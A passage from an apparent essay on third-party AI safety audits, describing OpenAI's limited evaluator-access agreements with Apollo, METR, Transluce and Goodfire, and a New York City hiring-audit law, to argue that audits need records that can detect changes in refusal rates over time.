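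OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors may receive access to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's access also includes records of changes made during training. This is much of what an auditor would want, but the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the published plans includes comparing ChatGPT's refusals to the public at two dates.

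Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms the same way. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, can request redactions and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

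A legal duty to audit doesn't necessarily produce the records needed to compare two dates. Cen and Alur examine a New York City law that requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Auditors normally have to use historical data from the tool's use, which would suit a before-and-after comparison, but the rules allow them to leave out particular periods if they disclose the omission. A refusal audit that followed the same rules and left out the months before a change would have no baseline for detecting a loosening.
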